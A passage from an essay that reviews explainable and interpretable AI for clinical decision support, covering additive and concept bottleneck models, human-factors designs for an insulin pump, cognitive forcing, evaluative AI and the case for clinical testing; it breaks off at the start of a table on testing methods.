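The odds are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving, and taking their logarithm lets the contributions be added together. A reader can look at the curve for temperature and see how much any fever adds. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a pneumonia model in which a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1 to the log-odds, enough to raise a risk of 10% to about 23%. That model also includes terms for selected pairs of inputs, and a reader can view each one as a heat map. The sepsis model's interaction between lactate and blood pressure would have its own heat map.

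A **concept bottleneck model** is meant for images and other raw data. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to grade arthritis from knee X-rays. The network first estimates ten findings that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and then predicts the grade from those estimates alone. A radiologist who thinks a supposed spur is a flaw in the image can correct that estimate and see whether the grade changes. She can't read how the network got from the pixels to the spur, but she can check the X-ray herself to judge whether the spur is there.

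### What a model learned about asthma

In the mid-1990s, researchers on an American project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. A less accurate system expressed what it had learned as readable rules, and one of them was that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

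The rule made no medical sense, but it accurately described the records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The data showed how patients fared with the care they received, but the project required predictions of how they would fare without it. A hospital that sent asthmatics home because of their low death rate would have withdrawn the treatment that kept the rate low.

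The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern, though they could not look inside to check. They knew several ways to correct it, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive care and so looked safe to send home. The researchers chose logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single weight that anyone could change.

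Two decades later, Caruana's group trained their additive model on records of 14,199 patients from the project. The model again predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original researchers had not noticed. In a 2022 talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana added that the unrepaired model suits a health insurer predicting deaths under usual care, but should not be used to decide on treatment.

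The story is strong evidence for inspecting models but weaker evidence against post hoc explanation. An attribution method might have exposed the asthma pattern in the neural network too. Rudin concedes this about a similar fault in a network that relied partly on the word "portable" on chest X-rays, which indicated the type of machine. The additive model's clearer advantage is that its developers can repair it by deleting a term or redrawing a curve. But if they delete the asthma term and keep the one for chronic lung disease, some of the effect of early treatment probably remains in the model.

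### Whether readable models are less accurate

Many people think opaque models predict better than readable ones, and some argue that accuracy matters more than explanation. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful measurements. Her theoretical reason is that data are limited, so many different models often fit them almost equally well. If there are enough of these models, at least one is probably simple. She presents this as a reason to expect accurate readable models, not as a proof that every problem has one.

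Results on tabular records support her argument well. Researchers often compare models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above one who did not. On the pneumonia data, Caruana's additive model with pairwise interactions scored 0.858, against 0.849 for the best opaque model tested. On a much larger set of hospital readmissions, both scored 0.78. But the pneumonia comparison left out the old neural networks, which had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, while the additive model beat it by 0.014.

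A more recent clinical comparison, *Investigating Protective and Risk Factors and Predictive Insights*, predicted mental health problems among Aboriginal women around the time of birth. An additive model had an AUC of 0.821, compared with 0.795 for the best opaque model. However, *Explainability in action* cites repeated findings that models combining many decision trees outperform linear models on small and medium-sized health datasets. That counts against logistic regression more than against additive models, which can fit curved relationships.

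Results from outside medicine are mixed as well. *XNNTab* (2025) reports that a new kind of neural network outperformed standard interpretable models on nearly every dataset tested, though its developers had an interest in that result. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) concludes that additive models are competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but weaker where the outcome depends on many inputs acting together. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification tasks, such as deciding whether a patient has sepsis. A hospital therefore cannot assume that one method will suit all its problems.

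It is sensible to try readable models first and measure any loss in accuracy. Rudin proposes two rules that would encourage this. The stricter rule would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. The milder rule would require companies selling opaque models to report how accurate readable alternatives are. Neither rule would deprive patients of a more accurate system, so both are easier to defend than requiring explanations from every system.

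Images are harder because points and curves are no use for single pixels. Koh's group found no loss of accuracy on knee X-rays, where the typical error on a scale from 0 to 3 was about 0.42 for their best concept models and 0.44 for an ordinary network. In telling 200 bird species apart, the concept models were wrong 20% to 24% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. Knees may have been the easier test because radiologists already use those ten findings to decide the grade, while many diagnoses have no such agreed list.

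Correcting the findings can improve accuracy further. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten estimates with the true values, the typical error fell to about 0.3. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), a study of cancer imaging, the same kind of correction raised AUC by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for nodules. But both studies used simulated clinicians who always knew the right answer. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) warns that corrections don't consistently help when the images differ from those used in training, as they may at a new hospital.

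Concept models can also be less readable than they look. If a network passes on "bone spur" as 0.83 instead of yes or no, it can encode other information in the exact number. Researchers call this leakage, and *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) warns that it hides the model's real reasoning from the people overseeing it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds that a person who corrects the concept may also change the hidden information without knowing it. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) replies that most of these objections are too vague to test, and that a partial explanation is still useful. That may be true, but Rudin recommended readable models because their explanations are complete.

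There is less evidence for **text**. Developers can turn notes into a table first, and Caruana's readmission data included summaries of doctors' notes. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) describes a concept model that recognised fraudulent emails with 92% accuracy, but the study focused on the model's users and did not report an opaque model's accuracy for comparison. These methods produce scores or curves, so they cannot replace a language model that writes paragraphs of advice.

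### Whether a large model stays readable

The seizure score fits on a card, but Caruana's readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, and nobody will read them all. His group therefore sorts the terms for each patient by how much they add to the risk. Usually fewer than 100 matter, and a doctor may learn a good deal from the first few. One patient had a 93% predicted risk of readmission within 30 days, and the top of his list showed that he had been an inpatient 19 times in the past year.

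The doctor is now looking at a list much like a SHAP chart, though more trustworthy because it contains the actual numbers the model adds up. But she can no longer see the whole model, which is how researchers found the asthma term. The list can also be repetitive. That patient's four largest contributions were his total number of inpatient visits and his visits in the past twelve, six and three months, which largely overlap. If the developers removed one of them and retrained the model, the curves for the others would change.

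Rudin's standard is much stricter. She notes that people can handle only about seven items at once, and she prefers models small enough that a reader can see how all the inputs work together. Some decisions may be too complex to describe that briefly.

### Whether readers catch the errors

Even a short model improves safety only if its readers notice when it is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, who estimated the prices of flats with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. The two-input and eight-input models made the same predictions for almost every flat, so any difference in behaviour came from what participants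 were shown.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten New York flats and then priced twelve more. One group had no model. For each flat, the others guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. The last two flats were unusual. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms.

People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions, so in that sense they understood it. But on ordinary flats they followed it no more closely than people with the opaque eight-input model did, even though following it more closely would have improved their estimates. On the flat with three bathrooms, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not. The second experiment repeated the test on 750 people with prices cut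 to a tenth, and the results were the same. In both experiments, people who saw all eight weights made the largest errors on ordinary flats.

The researchers suspected that participants were so busy with the numbers that they overlooked what was unusual about the flat. In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every flat themselves before they saw the model, and seeing the weights no longer did any harm. In the fourth, with 800 people, the harm returned, but it essentially disappeared among those who were warned that the flat had an unusual combination of rooms.

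The participants weren't clinicians. Clinicians should be better at recognising an unusual patient than the public is at recognising an unusual flat, but they may also have less time to look. The remedies would be practical in a hospital, where software could flag unusual patients, prompt doctors for their own estimate first, and hide the model's weights until doctors ask to see them.

Concept models may do better. Bogani's group asked 363 people to judge whether emails were fraudulent. When the model was wrong, people who saw only its verdict were right 55% of the time, and people who also saw which concepts it had detected, such as time pressure, were right 68% of the time. That difference only just reached statistical significance, and across all the emails the concepts made no significant difference. A second study, on identifying sparrows, brought the total to 705 participants. The researchers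 concluded that concept models help only when the task seems difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people actively try out changes. Concepts may have worked better than a price per bathroom because a claim about time pressure prompts people to check the email again.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh's group do not conclude that developers should hide how models work. They designed the flat with three bathrooms by reading the model's weights and seeing where it would go wrong. The researchers who found the asthma rule also had time to study their model, with no patient waiting. Both cases favour readable models for the people who check a system before a hospital uses it. The experiments give much less reason to think that a doctor will catch an error because the formula is on her screen.

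## The case for continuous feedback and dialogue

A SHAP chart and a readable formula each explain a single output. The insulin pump in intensive care would change its output many times an hour, so an explanation of one change would soon be out of date. Human factors researchers conclude that explaining single decisions is the wrong design goal. They want clinicians to know, throughout a system's use, what it is doing, what data it has and what it will do next, and to be able to question it.

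Sujan and colleagues treat explanation as a dialogue in which clinicians explore a system's decisions by questioning it. They reached this view partly through their interviews about the pump. Intensive care nurses often spend a whole shift with one patient and form their own assessment of what the patient needs. If the pump follows a different assessment, or adjusts the rate without showing the change, the nurse loses track of the treatment. Staff wanted to know what the AI was doing and whether it was checking the same things they would. *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork* takes the same approach to explaining AI for aircraft maintenance.

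The nurse also has to give the machine information that monitors don't record. One nurse told the interviewers that she can sometimes look at a patient and know that the day will end badly. A doctor may also give a drug by hand without anyone writing it down. If the screen lists the drugs that the pump has taken into account, the nurse can see that this one is missing and add it.

Sujan, Pool and Salmon (2022), in *Eight human factors and ergonomics principles for healthcare artificial intelligence*, suggest that an AI system may come to resemble a new team member more than a new tool. They conclude that it should have a handover protocol for when it can't continue, comparable to the fixed order clinicians often follow when passing on a patient, such as age, time, mechanism, injuries, signs and treatments. The system must first detect that it can't continue. Handovers between people still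 go wrong even with a protocol, so a protocol may not be enough for AI systems either.

### What experts need from an explanation

*The need for the human-centred explanation for ML-based clinical decision support systems* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2023) turns this position into requirements. It treats the clinician and the software as a single unit performing a task, and draws on research into how experts make decisions and how people communicate. Sujan is one of the paper's six authors, so one group of researchers developed much of this position.

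Experts often use very little information. In older studies that Jia's group cite, radiologists relied on two to six cues and pathologists on one to four. They differed from novices in which information they chose and how they grouped it. Experts also find it hard to ignore irrelevant information once they see it, and this makes their decisions worse. Psychologists call this the dilution effect. A chart with 25 bars may therefore lead to worse decisions even if every bar is correct.

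The research on communication goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in conversation expect one another to give enough information, to be truthful, to keep to the point and to be clear. When something is unclear, the listener asks. Putting the two bodies of research together, Jia and colleagues derive four requirements:

- Give salient and timely information, because experts work from a few cues and irrelevant ones distract them.
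- Offer different types of explanation, because a chart of contributions answers some questions and a counterfactual answers others.
- Offer different levels of abstraction, because experts think in groups of related findings as well as single measurements.
- Make the explanation interactive, because experts differ in what they look at, and people reach an understanding over several exchanges.

Their example is a neural network that predicts whether a patient in intensive care is ready to come off a ventilator. Removing the breathing tube too early or too late can harm the patient, and hospitals report having to reinsert it in 3% to more than 30% of cases. The network uses 25 inputs, but doctors are more likely to ask broader questions, such as whether the patient's acid-base balance is right, and to answer them using several measurements. Jia's group sorted the inputs under six headings: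 acid-base balance, oxygenation, ventilation, circulation, psychological state and general information. The simplest way to score a heading is to add up the scores of the inputs under it.

Adding up the scores in a group can hide a conflict between them. If the acidity of the blood counts 0.2 in favour of removing the tube and carbon dioxide counts 0.2 against, the bar for acid-base balance will be zero, and the doctor won't see that the two findings disagree. Grouping is therefore safe only if she can expand the group to see each score, so the requirement for abstraction depends on the requirement for interaction.

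The paper also gives a counterfactual for a 78-year-old woman. Her score was 0.93, and a score above 0.5 meant that a patient was not ready. The method lowered her score to 0.17 by changing nine inputs. One was the ventilator's oxygen setting, which fell from 100% to 40%, but others were signs of recovery. The hypothetical patient had completed a trial of breathing without support and took 24 breaths a minute by herself, while the real patient took none. The changed inputs give a fair description of a patient who is ready, but it would be dangerous to use them as treatment instructions, because turning down the oxygen would not make the woman breathe.

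Jia and colleagues planned to test their ideas by measuring clinicians' performance and their understanding of the model, but the 2023 paper reports no results. The research on experts is a good reason to try the four requirements, but it doesn't show that software built to meet them would help clinicians catch errors.

### Sorting explanations by level of awareness

The requirements don't specify which information a particular clinician needs at a particular moment. *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)* (2022), which expands Sanneman and Shah's 2020 proposal, addresses this by sorting explanations into Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Explanations for perception cover what the system did or is doing. Explanations for comprehension cover why it did so and what the decision means for the system's goals. Explanations for projection cover what the system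 will do next, what it would do in a similar case, and what would have to change for it to act differently.

The framework's example is a rover looking for water on another planet, where an engineer monitors the rover's condition and a scientist monitors its experiments. At any point in a drive, the engineer should know how much charge the battery has, how much the drive will use, and whether enough will remain for the experiment at the destination. The display should give her that last answer even though she could work it out from other data, because such calculations are often too complex to do by hand in the time available. The scientist needs different information, and neither of them should have to see what only the other needs.

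Designers find out what a user needs by listing her goals, the decisions each goal involves, and the information each decision requires at each level. This method starts from her work rather than from what explanation software produces. The difference is large in practice because much XAI research deals only with comprehension. A SHAP chart might show a nurse why the insulin rate is 4, but not whether it is about to become 6.

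*SAFE-AI* also asks designers to state what a system is for, how it works and how well it performs, so that users trust it as much as it deserves and no more. A factory robot's display might state that it can lift 10 kilograms but cannot sense a person in its workspace. Trust should also differ between tasks. A partly self-driving car trained mostly on highways may drive reliably there but poorly in a city. Similarly, a pump might control blood sugar well after routine surgery but badly in septic patients on steroids, and a single accuracy figure would not show the nurse this difference.

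### The pump at its ceiling

The staff member who asked what the pump would do if blood sugar stayed at 25 at the usual maximum rate of 4 millilitres an hour also listed reasons the sugar might not respond. Patients with sepsis may be on steroids or adrenaline, both of which affect blood sugar. Staff may have started or stopped the patient's liquid feed. Other drugs may come in a 5% solution of dextrose, which is a sugar.

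The table applies *SAFE-AI*'s three levels to this situation at 14:15. The clock times, the predictions and the hard limit of 6 are invented.

| Level | What the display shows | What the nurse can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive | Sugar 25, unchanged for 15 minutes. Insulin 4 ml an hour, raised from 3 at 14:00. Usual ceiling 4, hard limit 6. On record: steroid at noon, feed running, no adrenaline. | Compare the record with what is happening at the bedside, and correct it |
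| Comprehend | Rate raised because sugar stayed above target. Predicted sugar by now: 24. Possible reasons for the difference: insulin not reaching the patient, something raising his sugar, or a false reading. | See that the pump's data cannot settle the matter, and check the line, the other drips and the sampling device |
| Project | Rate will stay at 4. If nobody responds by 14:25, an alarm will go to the doctor. If the nurse authorises 5, predicted sugar at 14:45 is 21 to 25. | Judge how long she has and what to do first |

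The possible causes in the comprehension row are sorted into three groups, much as Jia's team sorted the ventilator data. Each group calls for a different action. If steroids have made the patient resistant to insulin, he probably needs more of it. If the line has come loose, a higher rate will do nothing until somebody reconnects it, and then he may get too much. If the sampling device is picking up dextrose from a neighbouring drip, his real blood sugar may be far below 25, and more insulin could be dangerous.

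The pump should therefore stop at 4 rather than go on to 6, 8 and then 12, because the staff had planned to go no further and because it cannot distinguish between these situations. The difference between the predicted 24 and the measured 25 would be a weak reason to stop by itself, since a gap that small might be measurement error. The pump should also hand back control if readings keep differing from its predictions over a longer period, or if it loses data it needs.

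The pump should keep running when it hands back control, because switching off would leave the patient without insulin. It can hold its rate while the nurse investigates, but this is safe only for a short time, because even a rate of 4 is too high if the reading is false. Her first step may be to test a separate blood sample.

The clinician also needs warning early enough to act on it. Suppose the pump raises the rate by 1 every five minutes, and she needs ten minutes to finish with another patient and check this one. A warning at a rate of 4 would come ten minutes too late. She would need it at 2, but 2 is an ordinary rate, and most rises to 2 will not lead to a problem. A sensible design would mark the trend on the screen at 2 and sound an alarm only at 4. The alarm message could follow a fixed order, as clinical handovers do: what has changed, since when, how the pump has responded, what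 data it lacks and what decision is due.

Interaction helps most at this point. The nurse might enter a steroid that a doctor gave at two o'clock but didn't record, and see how the prediction changes. The new predictions need caution, because they come from the same model whose last prediction was wrong, and so are likely to be least reliable when the pump hands over control, which is when she most wants them. The display should show a wide range, as the invented one does, and perhaps no prediction once the readings are far enough from the model's predictions.

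### Asking the clinician to commit first

If the display ranked the three causes, a busy nurse might accept the top one without checking. Cognitive forcing is meant to prevent this by interrupting the automatic response. In its best-known form, the clinician has to record her own view before she sees the system's. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where people guard against automatic responses with checklists, "diagnostic time-outs," and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

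In the experiments on flat prices, seeing a model's weights did no harm once participants had first priced each flat themselves, which is encouraging. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions* describes an earlier experiment in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to consider why it might be wrong than when they saw ordinary explanations. But the versions that reduced overreliance most were often those people found frustrating or cumbersome. This is a practical problem in hospitals, where staff tend to work around steps they resent.

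*AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews this research and finds that forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. It also cites a study in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. That task is closer to clinical work than pricing flats or writing with an AI assistant, so the failure should count for more than just one study among several. Withholding information can also backfire. In another experiment, people who saw part of an AI's solution relied less on wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, but those who saw the complete solution did better still.

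The total time that forcing takes depends on how often it happens. A 20-second prompt adds little to the time needed for a decision to operate. But if a patient has twelve infusions and each produces one such prompt an hour, his nurse will spend four minutes of every hour answering them. She'll probably start entering whatever dismisses the prompt. For the insulin pump, it would make more sense to ask for her view only when the pump reaches its ceiling, and to keep the infusion running while she thinks.

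### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposes replacing recommendation-driven support with what he calls evaluative AI. Ordinary XAI gives an answer and then justifies it, an approach that *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) labels "recommend and defend". An evaluative system gives the evidence for and against each option without recommending any, and the clinician uses it to test her own hypothesis.

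One way to measure the evidence is called weight of evidence. For each finding, the software divides the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is true by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false, then takes the logarithm:

weight of evidence = log₂ [ P(finding if true) ÷ P(finding if false) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose a nurse suspects that insulin isn't reaching the patient, and the initial odds of this are 1 to 4, or a 20% chance. The patient's blood sugar has not fallen, which is four times as likely if she is right as if she is wrong, so its weight is +2. The pressure in the line is normal, which is half as likely if she is right, so its weight is −1. The total is +1, which doubles the odds to 1 to 2, or a 33% chance. She can see that the evidence is mixed but supports her suspicion overall, and that checking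 the line would be more useful than thinking further.

The sum is only correct if each finding adds separate information. Adding two readings from the same faulty sensor would count the same mistake twice. The software can also only show evidence for hypotheses that someone has included. If nobody has included "dextrose from the next drip", the nurse will find no evidence for it and may take that as a reason to rule it out.

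Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested this method against two others, one that gave a recommendation and one that gave only an explanation. Participants who saw weighed evidence made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than either comparison group. They were also slightly more likely than people given a recommendation to reject the AI when it was right. That is a small drawback in most settings, but rejecting correct advice about insulin also harms patients. Miller helped run the test, so independent replication in clinical work would strengthen the findings considerably. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) adapts the method to medical images and demonstrates it on skin cancer, showing users which visual features support or count against each diagnosis.

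Research on fact-checking offers indirect support. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online workers to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on eight claims or call for more research. Participants could open the documents behind each verdict, and they rated these the most useful source whether the AI was right or wrong. But when the system also supplied a written explanation, they consulted the documents less often, mostly returning to them when the explanation seemed flawed or insufficient. A fluent explanation can therefore draw attention away from the evidence, as Miller's argument would predict. The experiment did not test evaluative AI, though, because its AI gave verdicts.

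The same project shows how much time reviewing evidence can take. In pilot sessions without a time limit, people often concentrated on reading the documents and neglected the AI. The researchers then limited people to five minutes per claim, partly to make the task more realistic. Five minutes may be reasonable for choosing an antibiotic, but not for treating a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing. Defenders of evaluative AI largely accept this. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* recommends the approach for important decisions when there is time to explore the options, and notes that people may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation.

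Miller acknowledges that recommendations may work better for decisions made at scale. An insulin pump that adjusts its rate all day is one example, because it can hardly present the arguments for each adjustment and wait for a reply. His proposal suits cases where the pump stops at 4 and a nurse has to diagnose why. The system has just failed to predict the patient's response, so its ranked answer may do more harm than a list of findings for and against each possible cause.

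### Reciprocal interaction

Cognitive forcing and evaluative AI both deal with one decision at a time. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, proposes Bounded Reciprocal Adaptation for Clinician Engagement (BRACE), a design that carries the clinician's reasoning from one encounter to the next. BRACE concerns diagnosis rather than pumps.

Under BRACE, the system first shows the doctor an optional prompt to record the diagnoses she is considering, the findings that would separate them and how confident she is. If she doesn't answer, the system shows its own list straight away. It also skips the prompt when waiting could put the patient at immediate risk, for instance when a stroke is suspected, blood pressure keeps falling or a blood test shows a dangerous potassium level that nobody has noticed. This deals with the most serious objection to forcing, though it relies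 on the system to detect emergencies.

Greengrass illustrates the design with an invented patient who arrives at an emergency department with chest pain after a long flight. A scan rules out a clot in the lungs, and the doctor sends him home with a diagnosis of strained muscles. He returns 38 hours later, after two changes of staff. An ordinary record would show the diagnosis and the scan. BRACE would also show that the first doctor had set aside inflammation around the heart without ruling it out, and would list the findings that would confirm it. The new doctor looks for those findings and diagnoses the inflammation.

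The same idea would help at the insulin pump. If the nurse checked the line at 14:20 and suspected the steroid, the nurse on the next shift should see both the check and the suspicion, along with what would disprove it. Otherwise he'll see only a rate of 5 and a falling blood sugar, and will have no reason to expect trouble when the steroid wears off.

The system also adapts to the doctor. If she has recently overlooked an important distinction in one kind of case, it may raise that distinction earlier next time, though the medical evidence and advice stay the same. Greengrass would forbid the system from drawing conclusions about her competence or passing the record to her managers, because doctors who fear that a record may be used against them will leave out their doubts. He admits that hospitals may not follow these rules, since organisations often find new uses for data they already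 hold.

BRACE is a proposal, and nobody has yet tested whether it improves diagnosis or preserves skill. A study that Greengrass cites also gives reason for caution about dialogue in general. Clinicians working through difficult eye cases felt more confident and found the work easier with a conversational AI than without one, even in cases where they had changed a right answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. A system that answers every question fluently may leave a clinician feeling that she has examined a recommendation thoroughly when she has only heard more from the same source. In the pump example, the remedy is for her to check the line and the other drips at the bedside, which provide evidence that doesn't come from the model.

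### More feedback and more alarms

An obvious objection to continuous feedback is that intensive care staff already get too much of it. Sujan and colleagues cite an estimate that a staff member may be exposed to more than 1,000 alarms in a shift. Over twelve hours, that is one every 43 seconds. People who hear so many alarms respond late or not at all, which researchers call alarm fatigue. Alarm fatigue also contributed to industrial accidents such as the 1994 explosion and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven.

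A better model alone would not solve the problem, because emergencies are rare. Suppose a pump requires intervention once every 200 hours. Its alarm detects nine out of ten of these cases and sounds falsely in one out of every 20 other hours. In 2,000 hours of use, nurses will hear nine real alarms and about 100 false ones. Only about one alarm in twelve will be real, so nurses could reasonably stop hurrying to respond.

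The designers could require two abnormal readings in a row, 15 minutes apart. If false readings occurred at random, this would reduce the 100 false alarms to about five. But it would delay every real alarm by 15 minutes and would not prevent false alarms from persistent errors, such as those caused by dextrose near the sampling device.

Human factors researchers reply that feedback need not interrupt the nurse. The pump can show most information silently on its screen for her to check when she wants it, and should make a noise only when she needs to act. *SAFE-AI* recommends limiting both the amount of information in each message and the number of messages over a period. It cites several military studies in which showing people more about an automated system improved their performance without significantly increasing their workload. Good feedback can also save effort, because the nurse no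 longer has to work out where the rate is heading. It is uncertain whether the military results carry over to a ward with a thousand alarms a shift.

A quiet display helps only if somebody looks at it. A nurse with twelve infusions can't watch them all, even without the lapses of attention that Bainbridge described, and she'll tend to take silence to mean that all is well. Some interruptions are therefore unavoidable, so designers have to remove others. When the insulin pump reaches its ceiling, one message can replace separate alarms for the high blood sugar, the high rate and the unexpected response.

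Greengrass accepts that his prompts would add to the burden, and wants hospitals to record how often each kind appears, how much time it takes and how often clinicians decline or override it. Similar records for the pump would show which messages nurses dismiss without acting, although staff would still have to check whether those messages were false alarms or real ones that nurses had learned to ignore.

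## The case for relying on testing instead of explanation

Explanations, readable models and dialogue all leave the clinician to judge whether a system has handled her patient's case properly. Some researchers think she often can't judge this, even with these aids, and that hospitals should rely on evidence that the system works. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that the usual explanation methods may not deliver transparency, justified trust or protection from bias in individual decisions, and should not replace rigorous validation.

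They object to explaining a single recommendation for a single patient. But in a talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi recommended using explanations to audit and monitor systems and catch their flaws. Researchers found the flaws involving the priest's visits and the letter "R" this way.

The critics differ in emphasis, but their argument runs roughly as follows:

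1. A right recommendation helps the patient, and a wrong one can harm him however good the reasons for it look.
2. A post hoc explanation describes what influenced the model. It adds no evidence about the patient, so it cannot show by itself whether the recommendation is right.
3. Clinicians who see an explanation nevertheless feel that they understand the system, and may trust it more even when it is wrong.
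4. Tests can measure how often the system is right and whether patients do better with it.
5. Medicine already accepts such evidence for treatments that nobody can fully explain.
6. Hospitals should therefore validate systems thoroughly, monitor them in use and tell clinicians where they work.

Supporters of explanation will object that a doctor can check an explanation against what she already knows. If she knows that the laboratory mixed up two samples, and the explanation shows that the alert was based on the lactate result from one of them, she has reason to disregard the alert. Critics can accept this and still doubt that such cases are common enough to outweigh the false confidence that explanations create elsewhere. Only trials of explanations can settle this, because the answer depends on how clinicians behave.

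### Ersatz understanding

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, call this false confidence "ersatz understanding". They describe post hoc explanation as a second algorithm that imitates the first. Its developers fit it to the opaque model's predictions, not to patient outcomes. If the model wrongly rates a patient as safe, a good imitation will do the same and give reasons for the rating. Like Rudin's argument, this applies better to LIME than to Shapley values.

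An explanation can mislead doctors further when they combine it with what they already believe. A doctor who suspects pneumonia and sees "temperature" at the top of the explanation's list may build a story in which the fever, the cough and the software's output all support that diagnosis. Babic and colleagues call this a narrative fallacy and cite medicine's long record of treatments that made sense to doctors and later proved useless or harmful.

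An explanation can mislead a doctor even when it describes the model correctly. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with nearly 50 authors including Ghassemi, argues that XAI explains "the model, not the world". One of its examples is the suppressor variable, an input unrelated to the outcome that helps the model correct another input. Suppose a laboratory machine reads every lactate sample too high on some days. The laboratory also tests a control sample of known concentration, which reveals the size of the error. A model that subtracts this error from the patient's result will predict sepsis better, so an accurate attribution will give the control sample a large score. A doctor would be wrong to take the control result for a sign of illness, or to dismiss the prediction as absurd for using it.

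They give a simpler example from breast screening. A radiologist has found a lesion on a mammogram and must decide whether to order a biopsy. A good saliency map highlights the lesion, which she has already seen, so it doesn't help her decide. Afroogh and colleagues add that explanations tend to be least accurate for cases near the boundary between two outputs, where a clinician would most want help.

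They go too far in requiring every explanation to meet the standards of a scientific account of the world. A nurse who asks whether the insulin pump has accounted for the patient's noon steroid dose is asking about the machine, and a true answer is useful to her even though it doesn't explain the biology of insulin.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, a reply in the *Hastings Center Report*, accepts that the explanations are approximate but argues that they can still improve a clinician's working knowledge of the system, make her decisions with it more accurate and help her justify those decisions. If a trial found that patients did better when clinicians saw explanations, anyone who relies on testing would have to recommend them. The critics' position rules out requiring explanations without such evidence, but it does not show that they are useless.

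### Treatments that nobody can explain

The philosopher Alex John London is the best-known defender of comparing AI with other treatments. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) points out that doctors have always relied on much that they could not explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. Lithium steadies the mood of people with bipolar disorder, but the reasons remain uncertain. Afroogh and colleagues add paracetamol, which doctors have used safely for decades although its mechanism is still not fully understood.

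Where people know little about causes, a theory of why a treatment should work may be less reliable than a count of the patients who recovered. Doctors once gave heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, reasoning that this would prevent deaths because such heartbeats often precede sudden death. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but in a large trial published in 1989, patients who took either of two such drugs died more often than patients who took a placebo.

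A hospital that refuses an unexplained system must use something else, usually human judgement. London argues in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their own skill at diagnosis and prediction and underestimate statistical methods, which often outperform them. The reasons people give for their decisions are also not always the real ones. Afroogh and colleagues mention people who say they chose a seat for its comfort or the light when the true cause was their handedness. A doctor's colleague may likewise give a reason for lowering a dose that she thought of afterwards. But she can answer further questions, and the doctor has probably worked with her long enough to know where she tends to go wrong.

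According to Babic and colleagues, a doctor who prescribes a drug may know nothing about the design of the trials behind it, but she relies on its approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and on other experts' continued examination of it. Economists call something that people must take on trust a credence good. Afroogh and colleagues propose the same arrangement for AI, with qualified experts certifying a system so that clinicians can rely on it without understanding how it works.

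### What thorough testing involves

The comparison with drugs holds only if somebody has run the trials. Babic and colleagues report that the FDA had cleared most machine-learning medical devices through its 510(k) route. Manufacturers using that route must show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and they usually do not need to run a clinical trial. Babic and colleagues want regulators to demand well-designed trials for at least some higher-risk devices, and to ask how a device performs when its intended users operate it.

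The last requirement matters because a model can be accurate and still fail to help patients. A correct sepsis alert does not change care if doctors are already treating the patient for sepsis. A trial has to test the alert as staff use it, including their tendency to ignore it or follow it too readily.

Researchers can test a system in several ways, and each can miss something.

| Test | What it involves for a sepsis alert | What it can miss |
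|---|---|---|
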